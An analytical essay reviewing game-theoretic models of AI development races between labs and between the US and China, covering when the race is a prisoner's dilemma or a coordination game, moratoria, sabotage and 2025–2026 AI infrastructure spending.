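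If teams do not know even their own capability, they all choose the same safety level, µ/(*en*), again capped at 1. In 2013, "Racing to the precipice" described AI research as close to this state, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test scores for each new model, which brings them nearer to knowing everyone's capability, though a company's best internal model may be ahead of anything it has released.

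The model's formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Risk falls as capability comes to matter more, because teams gain less by skimping on safety. It also falls as enmity falls. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity through joint projects, shared discoveries and trust between nations. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on their model to study another tool, a promise by developers to share extraordinary profits. In the model's terms, the slogan "whoever wins AI wins" is a claim that enmity should be high. A government that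 believes the slogan will take fewer precautions, even if it is false.

Adding teams usually raises the risk. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. Going from two teams to five then lowers the risk from 3% to 1%, because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

Knowing a rival's progress can be dangerous for a similar reason. Suppose two strong teams have capabilities of 4.0 and 4.1, µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5. If each team knows only its own capability, both take full precautions and there is no disaster. If they also know each other's, the leader's safety level drops to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. But the same knowledge can also make a race safer. When µ is 1, a team with a capability of 0.7 chooses a safety level of about 0.47 if it doesn't know its rival's capability.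 If it learns that the rival's is only 0.1, it can take full precautions. This is why the second row of the table shows less danger when teams know each other's capabilities than when they know only their own.

### A race that luck partly decides

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide a close race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model a race between two states in which a higher score only improves the odds of winning. The size of the improvement depends on a parameter they call decisiveness, *m*. If *m* is 6, a state that is 0.1 ahead has about a 65% chance of winning. As *m* grows without limit, their formulas converge to those of the 2013 model.

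Public knowledge of both states' capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In the simulated case, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, it became more dangerous at an *m* of about 6. Below that, a small cut in safety adds too little to the chance of winning to tempt even closely matched states. The 2013 warning about information therefore applies only to some races. The finding that total ignorance is safest still held, at least compared with states knowing only their own strength.

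Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two historical races. The satellite race was public and close. After Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed American satellite programme, and the United States launched its first satellite within four months. They treat the missile gap as the opposite case, a race that secrecy made worse, and argue that credible disclosure might have prevented the build-up. This is doubtful because the American build-up continued after the satellite photographs came in. Building more missiles is also different from taking fewer precautions with each one. A better example for their argument is Einstein, who said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

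The bomb also shows how decisiveness can rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and funding and secrecy increased together. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that hype about fast and certain progress can be harmful in itself, because it leads states to believe that a small lead will be decisive.

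### Several developers who can each cause a disaster

AI companies do not stop when one of them releases a powerful model, and a careless runner-up can do damage too. Emery-Xu and colleagues added this to the race model by making overall safety depend on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's. The danger rose because each state got less of the benefit of its own caution and so took fewer precautions.

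Polborn went further with a model in which the least cautious player sets the risk for everyone. Every player brings a product to market, and less restrained products are more powerful. Being more careful than the most reckless player lowers a player's chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all players end up equally reckless. How reckless they are depends only on the player who values victory most. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also raises the concern that the least cautious AI developer may determine the outcome.

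Polborn's model also reverses the usual 2013 result that more competitors increase the danger. When players value the prize much less than survival, recklessness is highest with two competitors and falls with each one added, because a slightly more powerful product is less likely to change who wins when there are more players. In Polborn's equilibrium condition, the reward for slightly more power contains the factor (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of players. This factor is 0.25 for two players and 0.16 for five.

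A year later, Polborn and two colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). They model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, a larger part of the total goes into speed, and disaster becomes more likely. In Polborn's earlier model, an extra competitor lowers everyone's chance of winning, while in the joint model it splits up a budget that a larger firm would have spent more carefully. A two-sided race, such as one between two countries, is therefore the most dangerous kind in the earlier model and the safest in the joint one.

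Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that if a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally whoever moved first, it doesn't affect either side's decision about when to move, however large it is. This reasoning assumes that each side expects the other to go ahead anyway. If one side's restraint could prevent the catastrophe, the danger would affect its decision.

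The joint paper complicates matters for governments that want to limit chips or money. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are few firms, extra resources can leave more room for safety.

### One decision, and safety that always costs speed

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its level of safety once, but real developers watch each other for years and can respond. *To regulate or not* (2019) replaced the single choice with many rounds of development, in which developers who skip safety procedures save money and move faster but run a risk themselves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in such a race. Participants reacted to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose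 the unsafe option more often. This matches the follower's behavior in the two-team example, although a participant in an experiment has far less to lose than a government.

Repeated decisions also change the value of secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues thought it might sometimes help for teams to keep their progress secret, but warned in a footnote that this could hinder agreements. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) supported this warning in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, finding that hidden capabilities make mutual restraint harder to sustain.

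The assumption that every precaution slows development is also too strong. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, pointed out that an AI has to be safe in some respects to be useful. A bank will not buy a system that leaks its customers' data. Competition gives developers a reason to do that sort of safety work. The trade-off in the model applies only to precautions that customers neither notice nor pay for, which probably include protection against a rare loss of control.

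### How much each pressure adds

Developers might race because they are impatient, because they ignore the harm to others, or because they want to beat their rivals. The 2013 model does not separate these reasons, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) does. It models three labs from the time AI can automate machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field.

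Gan asks how much danger one more month of delay would have to remove before a lab accepted it. The unit is cumulative hazard, a running total of risk in which 0.01, or 1%, is close to one percentage point of probability when the total is small. With *N* labs, the answer is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize. Gan sets *r* at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. Impatience then contributes 0.25%. Each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, which adds 0.50%. The contest for first place adds 7.5%. A racing lab therefore refuses a month's delay unless it removes about 8.3%, while an industry under a common rule would accept it for 0.25%.

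In Gan's model, three racing labs get through the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing power each lab may put into capability research would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the risk to 6%. The difference comes from two pressures, the contest itself and each lab's failure to count all the danger of its own research. They multiply each other, so the contest's share of the difference depends on which pressure is removed first. If the contest disappeared but the labs still chose separately, the risk would fall to 12%, which attributes nearly the whole difference to the contest. If each lab had to count all the danger of its research while the contest continued, the risk would fall to 33%, which attributes only 39% of the difference to the contest. Gan's average over both orders is 65%.

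These figures depend heavily on assumptions. The 75% risk is a judgment from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set κ, which represents how strongly the contest drives labs, by assuming that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, not by observing them. If the risk is 25% instead, the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%. If it is below about 12%, no value of κ makes labs race at the assumed speed. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of only 5% to 10%, but Gan argues that full-speed development should be riskier than the general outlook those surveys cover.

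Gan agrees with the 2013 model that more competitors increase the risk. Two racing labs produce a 53% risk, three produce 75%, and four or five produce 81%. If one of three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the others also slow somewhat, but the risk falls only from 75% to 57%. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the labs would also put more into capability research, and the risk would still be about 54%.

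Gan's most surprising result is that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. In the 2013 model, two equally capable teams are the most dangerous pair, because either can win by dropping one more precaution. Gan's labs are also equally capable, but they share every discovery, so none can get ahead by hurrying. Knowing how far a rival has got therefore has a different effect from receiving everything it has found. In practice, labs would publish with delays and keep some work private. The model also leaves out foreign competitors. If American labs published everything, they would end the race among themselves, but Chinese labs would immediately get the same findings.

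## Two-country models: when the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Gan's common rule requires a government that can impose it on every lab. No government can do that to both the United States and China, so each country has to find restraint worthwhile for its own reasons. RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when restraint would be worthwhile in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks.

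### RAND's dividing line

Two countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that diverts resources from reducing risks to gain speed. Exactly one country reaches AGI first and gets a payoff of *A*. The other gets *B*, the value of using the technology later. The first-mover advantage is *A* − *B*.

If both countries make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the cautious one still comes first with probability *x*, which is below 50%. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* points when AGI arrives, whoever built it. This loss covers misuse of AI, loss of control and crises between great powers. It is easiest to read as a probability times the size of the harm, so a 10% chance of losing 160 points makes *c* equal to 16.

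Against a cautious rival, a country that is also cautious can expect 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. By accelerating it would get (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Acceleration raises its chance of coming first by 0.5 − *x*, and coming first is worth *A* − *B* more than coming second, so accelerating pays if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If its rival accelerates, the country incurs *c* whatever it does. Accelerating is then always better, because it raises the country's chance of coming first from *x* back to 50%. Both countries still prefer mutual caution to mutual acceleration, because it spares each of them *c*. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when the inequality holds, and a coordination game when *c* is larger than the left-hand side.

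Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. The left-hand side is then 0.2 × 80, or 16. These are the payoffs for a danger below that line and one above it:

| | *c* = 10 | *c* = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 66 for it, 34 for the cautious one | 51 for it, 19 for the cautious one |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 35 each |

When *c* is 10, a country gains 6 points by accelerating against a cautious rival, so a promise of mutual caution would not last. When *c* is 25, the same move loses it 9 points, so neither country wants to break the promise. Each still fears being the only cautious one, because in both columns a country gains 16 points by accelerating when its rival does.

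A country above the line therefore still needs confidence that its rival will be cautious. In this example, it should be cautious if it thinks the chance of that is at least 16/*c*. This threshold is 16% when *c* is 100, 64% when *c* is 25, and 94% when *c* is 17, just over the line. Two governments in that last position would find it almost as hard to hold back as they would in a prisoner's dilemma.

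### What caution saves

Much of this depends on the assumption that *c* falls on both countries as soon as either accelerates. A country whose rival is accelerating therefore can't avoid *c* by being cautious. It gets 44 − *c* if it is cautious and 60 − *c* if it accelerates, so *c* cancels out and accelerating is better by 16 points, however large *c* is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* relies on the same cancellation.

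The assumption is questionable, because a cautious country that wins has presumably built a safer system. Suppose instead that both countries lose *c* only if an accelerating country wins. A cautious country facing an accelerating rival then loses 0.7*c* on average, because the rival has a 70% chance of winning. With the same numbers as before, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is below about 23 and a coordination game when it is between 23 and 53. Above 53, each country is better off being cautious whatever the other does, so they don't need an agreement.

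Two accelerating countries might also be more dangerous than one, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their model. If one accelerating country lowers each side's payoff by 10 points and two lower it by 30, the lone accelerator gets 66, its cautious rival gets 34, and mutual acceleration brings only 30 each. The game is then what game theorists call chicken, in which each country does best by choosing the opposite of what its rival chooses. A country gains by convincing its rival early that it will accelerate no matter what, so public vows to win are a sensible tactic, but they are dangerous if both countries make them.

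The RAND model also rules out deadlock, because *c* is always positive, which makes mutual caution better for both countries. But Sarah Kreps argues, in a paper in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that accelerating AGI could make relations between the powers more stable. If that benefit outweighed the other dangers, *c* would be negative and both countries would be right to accelerate.

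Optimism can also cause deadlock. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that an actor that expects to win may prefer a race to a deal that makes it share the gains. In the example, a country that expects a 70% chance of winning an open race but only even odds under an agreement values mutual acceleration at 66 points when *c* is 10, and mutual caution at 60. Both governments can believe this at once, although their chances would then add up to 140%. *The Tragedy of Productivity* counters that no actor can be certain of winning and that a hasty winner runs the same risk of losing control as everyone else. Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, makes a similar objection to the arms race story in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), where she writes that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly".

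### Many rounds before AGI

Governments can change course before AGI arrives, so Abraham and colleagues also let the two countries play over repeated rounds. In each round, AGI does not arrive with probability *p*, and the countries collect an interim return, such as the income from ordinary AI products. The game ends when one country reaches AGI.

If each country picks one strategy and keeps it, interim returns can determine whether mutual caution is stable. With *c* at 10, accelerating alone gives a country 6 extra points when AGI arrives. If *p* is 90%, the countries can expect nine rounds of interim returns before then. Mutual caution is therefore stable if it gives a country at least 0.67 points more per round than accelerating alone. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier to sustain when the interim returns from caution are high and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon.

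But the same arithmetic can also undermine caution. With *c* at 25, a country that accelerates alone ends up 9 points worse off when AGI arrives, which is why the single-round game was a coordination game. If accelerating earned it more than 1 extra point in each of the nine rounds, it would accelerate anyway. Abraham and colleagues offer no evidence on which strategy earns more, though they note that minor accidents could cause a public backlash and stall a country that hurried. But customers will pay for a more capable model, which favours acceleration.

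Interim returns matter less if the countries can respond to each other. Suppose one betrayal again makes both race for good, a strategy known as a grim trigger. Suppose also that every strategy earns the same interim return. A cheater then has the better odds only in the round before its rival reacts, but it has to live with the danger whenever AGI arrives. It loses *c* for certain and gains 16 points only if AGI arrives in that one round. Caution is the better choice if

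*c* > 16(1 − *p*).

When *c* is 10, this holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below 62.5%. Two countries that would certainly race in the single-round game can therefore keep a pact in the repeated one.

A rival may need more than one round to notice the cheating, and the cheater keeps its better odds until then. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the pact can survive up to nine rounds of undetected cheating. At 25% it can survive three, and at 50% only one. So inspectors who are fast enough while AGI seems distant could be too slow once it seems close.

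In the repeated game, a single final victory ("whoever wins AI wins") does not by itself remove the threat of punishment for cheating, because neither country knows which round will be the last. If both knew, they would accelerate in that round and, by the same reasoning, in every round before it. Abraham and colleagues keep *p* constant, but it would probably fall as the technology matured, and a pact that had been stable for years could then collapse near the end.

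### A moratorium on superintelligence

In the RAND model, two cautious countries still race to AGI, only more carefully. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) asks whether pausing work on superintelligence altogether could be in both countries' own interest. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Most of its seven authors are philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium, but two, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. That affiliation is a reason to look closely at the numbers they put into the model, though anyone can check the algebra.

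In their model, a country gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − *W* for losing safely, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its system, both countries get −*C*. There is no upper limit on *C*, so a government can consider loss of control far worse than defeat. In "Racing to the precipice", a disaster was no worse than a hated rival's victory. A country that races adds 0.15 to its capability but runs a 15% risk of disaster if it wins, while a country that pauses runs no such risk. The leader's head start, Δ, is measured on the same scale as capability.

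The last variable, σ, determines how much luck affects the result. When it is close to zero, the country with even the slightest lead wins. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas one country always wins. In practice, σ works like decisiveness in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, except that a high σ means a less decisive race.

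Suppose two countries are equally capable, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1. Losing to the rival then scores 0, and *C* is the gap between defeat and loss of control divided by the gap between victory and defeat. Racing against a paused rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 82%, which is worth the danger only if *C* is below about 1.6. Pausing against a racing rival lowers that chance from 50% to 18%. But it also makes a disaster less likely, because the pausing country might still win, which justifies pausing once *C* is above about 8.9.

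Roussel and colleagues distinguish four "worlds" according to which outcomes are stable. Their formulas put the boundaries at these values of *C*:

| Leader's head start (Δ) | Preemption: both race | Trust: both race or both pause | Subversion: leader pauses, laggard races | Safe Harmony: both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
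| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

Trust is a coordination game. Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma but also covers other games. If the head start is 0.1 and *C* is 1, for example, the leader would pause if the laggard did, but the laggard would race even if the leader paused, so the leader races too. As in the 2013 model, only the laggard is tempted to race while the other side pauses.

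Subversion requires a longer head start. With one of 0.2, the laggard could make up most of the gap by racing, which would raise its chance of winning against a paused leader from 12% to 38%. The leader still pauses if *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, because it would rather accept those odds than make a disaster more likely by racing too. If the United States leads China by as much as Trump believes, it could be in this position, and would then have good reasons to pause alone and even better reasons to pay China to join it.

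Luck makes a pause easier to sustain. If σ doubles to 0.2, the boundaries for two equal countries fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing improves a country's odds less. A smaller prize also helps. With *W* at 0.7 and σ back at 0.1, the boundaries are about 0.8 and 5.9.

The 15% risk estimate is much less certain than the algebra. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys in which researchers' median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5%, while between 38% and 51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of an outcome that bad. They chose 15% as a reasonable figure for a broader set of catastrophes, including a permanent loss of control. But these are estimates of the overall risk from AI, and the model needs the extra risk of racing compared with pausing. The model also assumes that a pause removes all the danger, which would require the safety research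 to succeed. If racing carried a 5% risk and gave a correspondingly smaller boost, the boundaries for equal countries would be 2.9 and 5.2. The prisoner's dilemma region would then be larger, and so would the region where both countries pause without needing any trust.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly take loss of control seriously. They cite polls, a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures, a declaration by 28 countries at that year's Bletchley Park summit, and the safety institutes that governments founded afterwards. This is good evidence about researchers and the public, but weaker evidence about the two governments in the model. They also cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

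### If a pause means that nobody builds it

In the Leuven model, even if both countries pause, one ends up with a safe superintelligence and the other comes second. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, assumes more simply that if both pause, nobody builds anything and both get 0. A country that builds alone either wins or causes doom for everyone. If doom is *k* times as bad as winning is good, building alone is worthwhile only when the risk of doom is below 1/(1 + *k*). The game therefore stops being a prisoner's dilemma at a 10% risk if doom is nine times as bad, and at a 1% risk if it is 99 times as bad.

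This formula doesn't include how bad losing would be for a country, because a country cannot lose to a rival that has paused. The post uses this point to answer people who defend racing by describing how terrible it would be if China won. In the RAND model, however, how bad losing would be does matter, since a lower *B* raises the first-mover advantage.

The fear of losing still affects how much a country needs to trust its rival before it pauses. Suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and the risk of doom is 20%. If losing is exactly as bad as winning is good, a country should pause when it is at least 44% sure that its rival will. If losing is five times as bad, it has to be at least 71% sure. So someone who dreads a Chinese victory can accept that the race is a coordination game and still reasonably insist on strict inspections.

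### When the choice is sabotage

In all these models, a country can improve its odds only by going faster. A real country could also slow its rival down. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, starts with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring both countries the highest economic growth, but they end up sabotaging each other.

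Root then adds three complications: "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated rounds, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each makes the rivalry worse. In the 2025 model, by contrast, repetition can allow countries to keep a pact they would otherwise break. The two results are compatible because repeated play makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it, so a long race will not necessarily calm down by itself.

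The danger from AGI itself also enters at a different point. Abraham and colleagues include it from the start as *c*, while Root adds it last, as a risk of misuse, misaligned systems and proliferation that accumulates over time. Only this addition could create the conditions for countries to cooperate, by trying to stop the technology from spreading.

If sabotage is the main threat, an agreement on the speed of development addresses only part of the problem. A country could verify that its rival had stopped a training run and still expect a cyberattack on its own data centres. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, proposes combining mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience helps even if the rival doesn't cooperate, because a country that can withstand sabotage has less reason to strike first.

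### What governments could measure

Some of the quantities in these models can be measured at least roughly. Outsiders can estimate the capability gap from the two countries' released AI systems. Labs know how many weeks their safety tests take and how much computing power their safety researchers use, which would help estimate how far caution sets a country back. Companies' accounts show the interim returns on the strategy they chose, but not what they would have earned by being more or less careful.

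The chance that AGI arrives in the next year has to be forecast without any earlier cases to go by. The first-mover advantage and the harm from losing control are even more speculative. According to the LessWrong post, Amodei and Elon Musk have each put the probability of disaster at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero". A government would also have to decide how bad the disaster would be compared with losing the race. One reader commented under the post that individual leaders may weigh this differently from their countries, because a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing could see winning quickly as a matter of life and death.

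A government can sometimes tell which game it is in without knowing every number in the RAND inequality. Since *x* cannot be negative, a country that accelerates alone can gain at most half the first-mover advantage. If *c* is larger than that, the race is a coordination game even if acceleration guarantees victory. Two governments could therefore agree on which game they are in even if they disagree about who is ahead.

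The two governments would still have to agree about the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same beliefs, but suppose that one government in their example puts *c* at 25 and the other puts it at 10. The less worried government will accelerate whatever its rival does. The more worried one can foresee this and will accelerate too, because by its own estimate it gets 35 points by accelerating and only 19 by being cautious. Inspections would not help, since the less worried government does not intend to hold back. Evidence of the danger might help, so the more worried government has a selfish reason to share its safety research. But the rival would have to consider whether the warning was a trick to slow it down, and it would probably trust its own experiments more than its competitor's.

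## The spending race of 2025 and 2026

No government can measure what it would gain by reaching AGI first, but listed companies must report their spending to shareholders. Their accounts can be used to check two parts of the leadership argument: that a country gains a lead by spending more, and that it has to spend because its rival does.

### Who spends what

Most of the money comes from four American companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects their forecasts of capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. For 2026, Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Google $195 to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 to $145 billion. Together they expect to spend $720 to $740 billion, and they had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September. Some of this pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

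Stargate's spending is harder to count. OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX announced the project at the White House in January 2025. They planned to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion, according to the Vietnamese outlet Soha's *Siêu dự án trí tuệ nhân tạo Stargate*. The first site, in Abilene, Texas, has started operating, but much of the rest consists of contracts. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank company, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). That is about as much power as all of New York City draws in a summer heatwave, according to HK01's *阿里雲估AI開支將超3800億 擴展在港數據中心* (2026). The lease commits OpenAI to paying later, and adding Stargate to the companies' own budgets can count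 the same chips twice, because Oracle owns chips that OpenAI uses.

China spends much less, but analysts disagree about the size of the gap. The table compares three estimates for 2026. Stan's *China’s AI financing gap* (2026) and 世界新聞網's *中衝刺AI基建 今年資本支出倍增至9320億* report figures from Rhodium Group, an American research firm. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026) reports those of a team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, and Wallstreetcn's *AI大战* reports those of the bank Goldman Sachs.

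| Estimate by | What it covers | China | United States | China's level as a share of the American one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group | AI infrastructure | $139 billion | about $800 billion | 15–20% |
| China Finance 40 Forum team | All AI-related spending | $220 billion | $840 billion | about 26% |
| Goldman Sachs | Capital expenditure of the largest cloud companies | $100 billion | over $750 billion | about 13% |

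Spending is also a poor guide to computing power, because a dollar buys more data-centre construction in China but often less computing. Goldman Sachs says data centres cost much less to build in China, which by mid-2025 had 60% as much data-centre capacity as the United States. But Chinese AI chips deliver only 10% to 30% as much computing per unit of power as imported ones, and the same amount of computing costs two to four times as much with them, according to the Goldman figures in 聯合新聞網's *陸資料中心容量世界第二*.

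Companies provide most of the money in both countries. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) attributes most of the growth of Chinese AI to private technology firms, while the state adds investment funds, laboratories and subsidised computing. Economists estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to a New York Times report relayed in Enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*. That averages less than $8 billion a year. In 2025 the government and state banks promised hundreds of billions more, but not all of it for AI. Caixin Global (2025), for example, described a 500 billion yuan ($70 billion) financing instrument that also covers other emerging industries.

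Some Chinese announcements get counted more than once. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that China was preparing to put 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) into data centres over five years. Officials had given the same figure in January 2025, as Trivium China (2026) pointed out, when they projected the total investment that new guidelines would bring about. That is roughly $60 billion a year, or about what the four American companies spend in a month.

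Most of the money for the European Union's InvestAI is meant to come from private investors. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced it in February 2025 as a plan to mobilise €200 billion, including a €20 billion fund for very large data centres. Private investors had pledged €150 billion of the total. The Gulf states have public money to spend, but they mostly invest it alongside American companies, which makes them backers of the American side more than a third competitor. MGX is one of Stargate's founders, and the Emirati company G42 is building a campus in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI as a customer.

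### How companies and officials use the rivalry

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race". In its opening statement, Trump called it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan's introduction, as Asia Times quotes it, adds that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economically and militarily. The plan contains over 90 measures to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and promote American AI abroad.

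OpenAI had made a fuller case that March, when the government asked for proposals. Lehane (2025), its head of global affairs, wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030 and could quickly mobilize energy, talent and enormous sums. He considered the American lead narrow and shrinking. He wanted the world to build on American systems, because countries that built on Chinese ones would expose their data and infrastructure to Beijing. He argued that more investment would keep improving AI, because the gains from extra resources had been predictable over many orders of magnitude. He expected it also to bring the United States hundreds of thousands of jobs and a modern electricity grid.

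Some people who worry about AI's dangers want a larger lead too. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's view that democracies need as large a lead as possible to have room to slow down. "Racing to the precipice" supports this up to a point, because the leader in its model takes more precautions when further ahead.

Lehane also used the rivalry to argue for two changes that would benefit OpenAI directly. The first was relief from state laws. He counted 781 AI bills in American states and argued that states could enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. He proposed that companies joining a voluntary federal partnership be protected from liability and exempted from state rules on the security of the most capable models. As an example of such a rule, he cited SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor had vetoed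 in 2024.

The other concerned copyright. Lehane argued that Chinese developers probably already had access to all the same data and were unlikely to respect American copyright. If so, stopping American companies from training on copyrighted works would put them at a disadvantage and do little for authors.

Both arguments describe a real asymmetry. A state has few means of enforcing its rules on a company in Hangzhou whose model anyone can download. But authors would still gain if American companies paid them and Chinese companies did not, and the harm to competition depends on how much the payments would slow American developers. Safety rules are also what competitors in a multipolar trap give up. If a rule prevents a disaster that would also hit the United States, China's lack of that rule is a poor reason to drop it.

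OpenAI would save money under both proposals even if China had no AI industry, so its support for them is weak evidence that competing with China requires them. Just Security found that federal limits on state laws and competition with China were common themes in the submissions, though Meyer (2025) noted in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that the largest companies did not all want the same things. The argument has had mixed success in Congress, where the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

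### When competitive spending cancels out

If one rival's spending only offsets the other's, both could save money without changing who wins. The economist Gordon Tullock published the standard model of this in 1980. Two rivals compete for a prize worth *V*. They spend *x* and *y*, neither gets the money back, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of the total. The first rival can expect

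*Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

An extra dollar raises its chance of winning by *y*/(*x* + *y*)², so it keeps adding dollars until *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)² falls to 1. If both value the prize equally, they spend the same amount and the condition becomes *x* = *V*/4, so each spends a quarter of the prize's value and together they spend half.

For a prize of 800, each spends 200, has even odds, and can expect 400 − 200 = 200. If each spent 100, the odds would still be even and each could expect 300. The trouble is that neither would stay at 100:

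| | B spends 100 | B spends 200 |
|---|---|---|
| A spends 100 | 300, 300 | 167, 333 |
| A spends 200 | 333, 167 | 200, 200 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both end up spending 200.

One of Lehane's own claims suggests that AI spending can cancel out in this way. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, the gap between two countries depends only on the ratio of their spending. If both countries double their budgets, both get better AI but the gap stays the same, because log 2*x* − log 2*y* equals log *x* − log *y*.

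The main reason the contest model does not fit is that both rivals get better AI and customers pay for it. Suppose every dollar spent brings back *r* dollars in useful products. A dollar then costs 1 − *r*, and each rival spends *V*/(4(1 − *r*)). If *r* is 0.5, each spends 400 instead of 200, gets 200 back, and is still 200 out of pocket. Partial returns therefore increase spending without reducing the waste. If the products pay for all the spending, however, a pact to build fewer data centres would save nothing.

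It is too early to tell how close *r* is to 1. Rhodium estimates that revenue from Chinese AI labs covers less than 8% of this year's infrastructure spending, but this understates the return because servers last several years and companies such as Tencent also use AI to sell advertising and cut their own costs. In the United States, Amazon's third-quarter cloud revenue rose 39% from a year earlier to $46 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. Not all of that growth comes from AI.

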